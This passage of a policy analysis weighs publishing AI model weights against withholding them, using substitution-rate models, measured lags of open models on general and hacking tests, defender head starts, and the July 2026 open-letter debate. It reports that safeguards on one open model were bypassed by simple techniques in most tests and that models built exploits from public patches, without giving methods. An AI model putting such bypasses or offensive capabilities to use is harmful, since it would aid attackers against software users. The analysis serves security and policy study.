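θ is how much worse publishing would be than withholding if adversaries had no other channel, divided by all the harm that immediate access would let them do. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, and Commey's assumed rate of 0.95 is fast enough to justify publishing. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15, and 0.95 is much too slow. With enough casual misuse or irreversible damage, θ reaches 1 and no speed of substitution justifies publishing.

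Commey then uses a more complicated model to compare four policies: offering only hosted or vetted access, giving selected defenders a head start and publishing later, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with very few. Safeguards may still deter casual misusers, although skilled users can remove them.

Under the baseline assumptions, giving defenders a head start is the best option, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Hosted access is clearly worse, and publication with few safeguards is worst. The best head start lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because the calculation allowed no more than two years.

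Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. For example, hosted access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges of values were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide.

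Hosted access was best in 25.3% of the combinations with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% of those with the fastest, as opponents of withholding would expect. But its share rose from 2.5% where casual misuse was least harmful to 38.2% where it was most harmful. In this model, then, the case for hosted access depends more on how much harm casual misusers would do than on how quickly states can find another model.

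### How far open models lag

The time between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability is the closest available measure of the wait for a substitute. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an average overall lag of around three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for hacking.

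Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability too, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The researcher Sebastian Raschka has compared overall ability by finding the earlier date on which a closed model matched each open model's score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his results. *How far behind are open models?*, which is less favourable to open models, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen.

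| Measurement | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | Overall ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
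| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, by GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Raschka's figure of 93 days was correct on 3 December, but it includes the 29 days since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The model was 64 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

The two hacking figures come from different tests and models, so they do not show that the lag grew between July and October. AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and NIST, the American standards institute, reports a similar result from US evaluators. On long attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched a model nearly seven months older. Those networks had no active defenders, and AISI did little to get the best performance from the open models.

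Commey's rates now look too low for anyone who can run a large open-weight model. If the average wait is five months, the rate is 2.4 a year, and 91% of this group would have a substitute within a year. But Commey cautions that the lag between release dates is different from the time an actor needs to obtain a substitute and put it to use. A buyer who lacks the chips to run a model must still wait after its weights are released.

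### Shared channels and poor substitutes

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, adversaries, defenders and casual misusers could all download it on the same day. In Commey's model, however, each group's wait for a substitute is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that other developers' publications contribute 0.60 a year to the rates at which both adversaries and defenders obtain a substitute, and that private channels add 0.35 for adversaries and 0.10 for defenders. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders have a substitute, the same as if their waits were independent. But the chance that adversaries have one while defenders do not falls from about 30% to 15%. The 0.60 is invented, but any shared channel lowers this chance, so restriction is less likely than under Commey's assumption to leave defenders without a model that their adversaries already have.

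If casual misusers can also use those publications, 45% of them have a substitute after a year, and releasing one more model adds 0.55 units instead of almost 1. Opponents of withholding can fairly argue that one developer's restraint does little to stop casual misuse while others keep publishing. That argument would be much weaker if China's draft export controls ended most large releases.

Even a single group's channels are linked. Anthropic traced distillation to resellers that also sell ordinary access, so closing a reseller could cut off both. A chip shortage slows the training of a new model and makes a stolen one harder to run. In such cases the rates no longer simply add, and one measure can have a larger effect than the fall from 61% to 57%.

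The substitute may also be worse than the original. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint British and American evaluation that tested, among other things, whether models could turn a known flaw into a complete attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 could be treated as a near equal of the leading models as a programming assistant, but not as an attack tool.

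The gap was smaller when the company Vals tested models on mock corporate networks in November. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, DeepSeek averaged 73% and Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, averaged 81%. An attack cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6-Sol. An attacker who can afford many attempts may prefer the cheaper model even if each attempt is a little less likely to succeed.

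Few who download Kimi K3 have the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, and the open models that need less equipment are weaker. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on a Mozilla report, puts the best open-weight model that fits on one server 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the leading models within a year, so an actor with little equipment may wait much longer than four months.

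Lack of hardware affects both sides. A small hospital has no cluster of 64 chips, but it can legally rent one or pay an American company that hosts the model. An organisation under blocking sanctions has to smuggle chips or find a host elsewhere. Lack of hardware therefore probably slows most sanctioned users more than it slows defenders in open economies, which weakens the claim that withholding weights delays the wrong people.

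An American developer that withholds weights hardly delays China's military, which has strong domestic models. Commey concludes that withholding is worthwhile in this case only if the casual misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. Russia relies more on foreign weights, but would probably be affected only if developers in general stopped publishing them.

### A head start for defenders

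A developer can also let defenders use a model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By late September, five months later, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of tests.

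Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was defending its own release policy. GLM-5.3 may also be less capable than Mythos Preview. If Barry's lag of 6–7 months counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Finding 10,000 flaws also does not mean that they have been repaired.

Commey's Proposition 5 gives the chance that a defender deploys protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the head start ends:

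P = [μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey assumes a μ of 2.5, which means defenders take just under five months on average to deploy protection. A six-month head start then succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year head start 70%, but even a longer one never succeeds more than 72% of the time. If defenders take two years on average, a one-year head start succeeds only 26% of the time. Helping defenders deploy protection faster can therefore achieve more than extending the head start.

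Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit. Giving both sides the same better model speeds both up, but the attacker still tends to finish first. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's losses hardly change.

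Giving only the defender early access does help in this game. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. These figures are less precise than they look, because the researchers got their success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert, and the best head start fell to about 12 weeks when there was one flaw to repair instead of two.

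Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker has only the previous model until the head start ends. A rival may publish a comparable model sooner, and 168 days is well within the 4–7 month lag AISI measured. In their game, an attacker can learn from a repair only after the defender has shipped it. But in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks after the repairs were public but before users received them, for about $1,000 each. For open-source software, publishing a repair can therefore use up part of the head start.

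Who gets early access also matters. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to check flaws found with AI and report them to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. It might bring the benefits of early access to organisations that no developer would pick as partners, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

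### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

The argument about delay became public in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared on 24 July, opposed such restrictions. The letter began with 25 signatories. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 by early August, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which joined late.

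The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also think relying on a few closed models is itself dangerous, because someone could breach them or they could fail in ways outsiders cannot see. With open weights, many more people can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

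Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign. In a 27 July reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that open weights widen access, increase competition in some uses and give customers more control. He also agreed with the signatories that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with improper distillation. He argued that banning American companies from using open models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

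Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression, which could happen whether or not anyone publishes weights. The most dangerous model might be one that its developer trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army. Keeping American weights private would not stop that, so he would restrict chips and chipmaking equipment and crack down on large-scale distillation. In Commey's terms, he wants to lower the adversaries' rate instead of relying on one developer to hold back.

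On misuse by others, he rejects the idea that broad access “necessarily helps defenders more than attackers”. That is a stronger claim than the signatories made. They wrote that open models broaden defensive capability and that openness “may be” one of the most important paths to safety. But their conclusion holds only if defenders' gains outweigh attackers' gains, and the letter contains no evidence of how much either side gains.

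Amodei's counter-example is biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Giving defenders the weights on the same day would then help them very little. The letter discusses defence only in cybersecurity and does not mention biological weapons. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw, and Hugging Face's experience supports the signatories.

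Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines to run them on.

Amodei and the signatories also both favour testing, but at different times. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release, and he thinks they would have to be global to work. The signatories want evaluation and protections tied to “real and demonstrated harms”. By the time anyone has demonstrated harm from published weights, the developer can no longer withdraw them.
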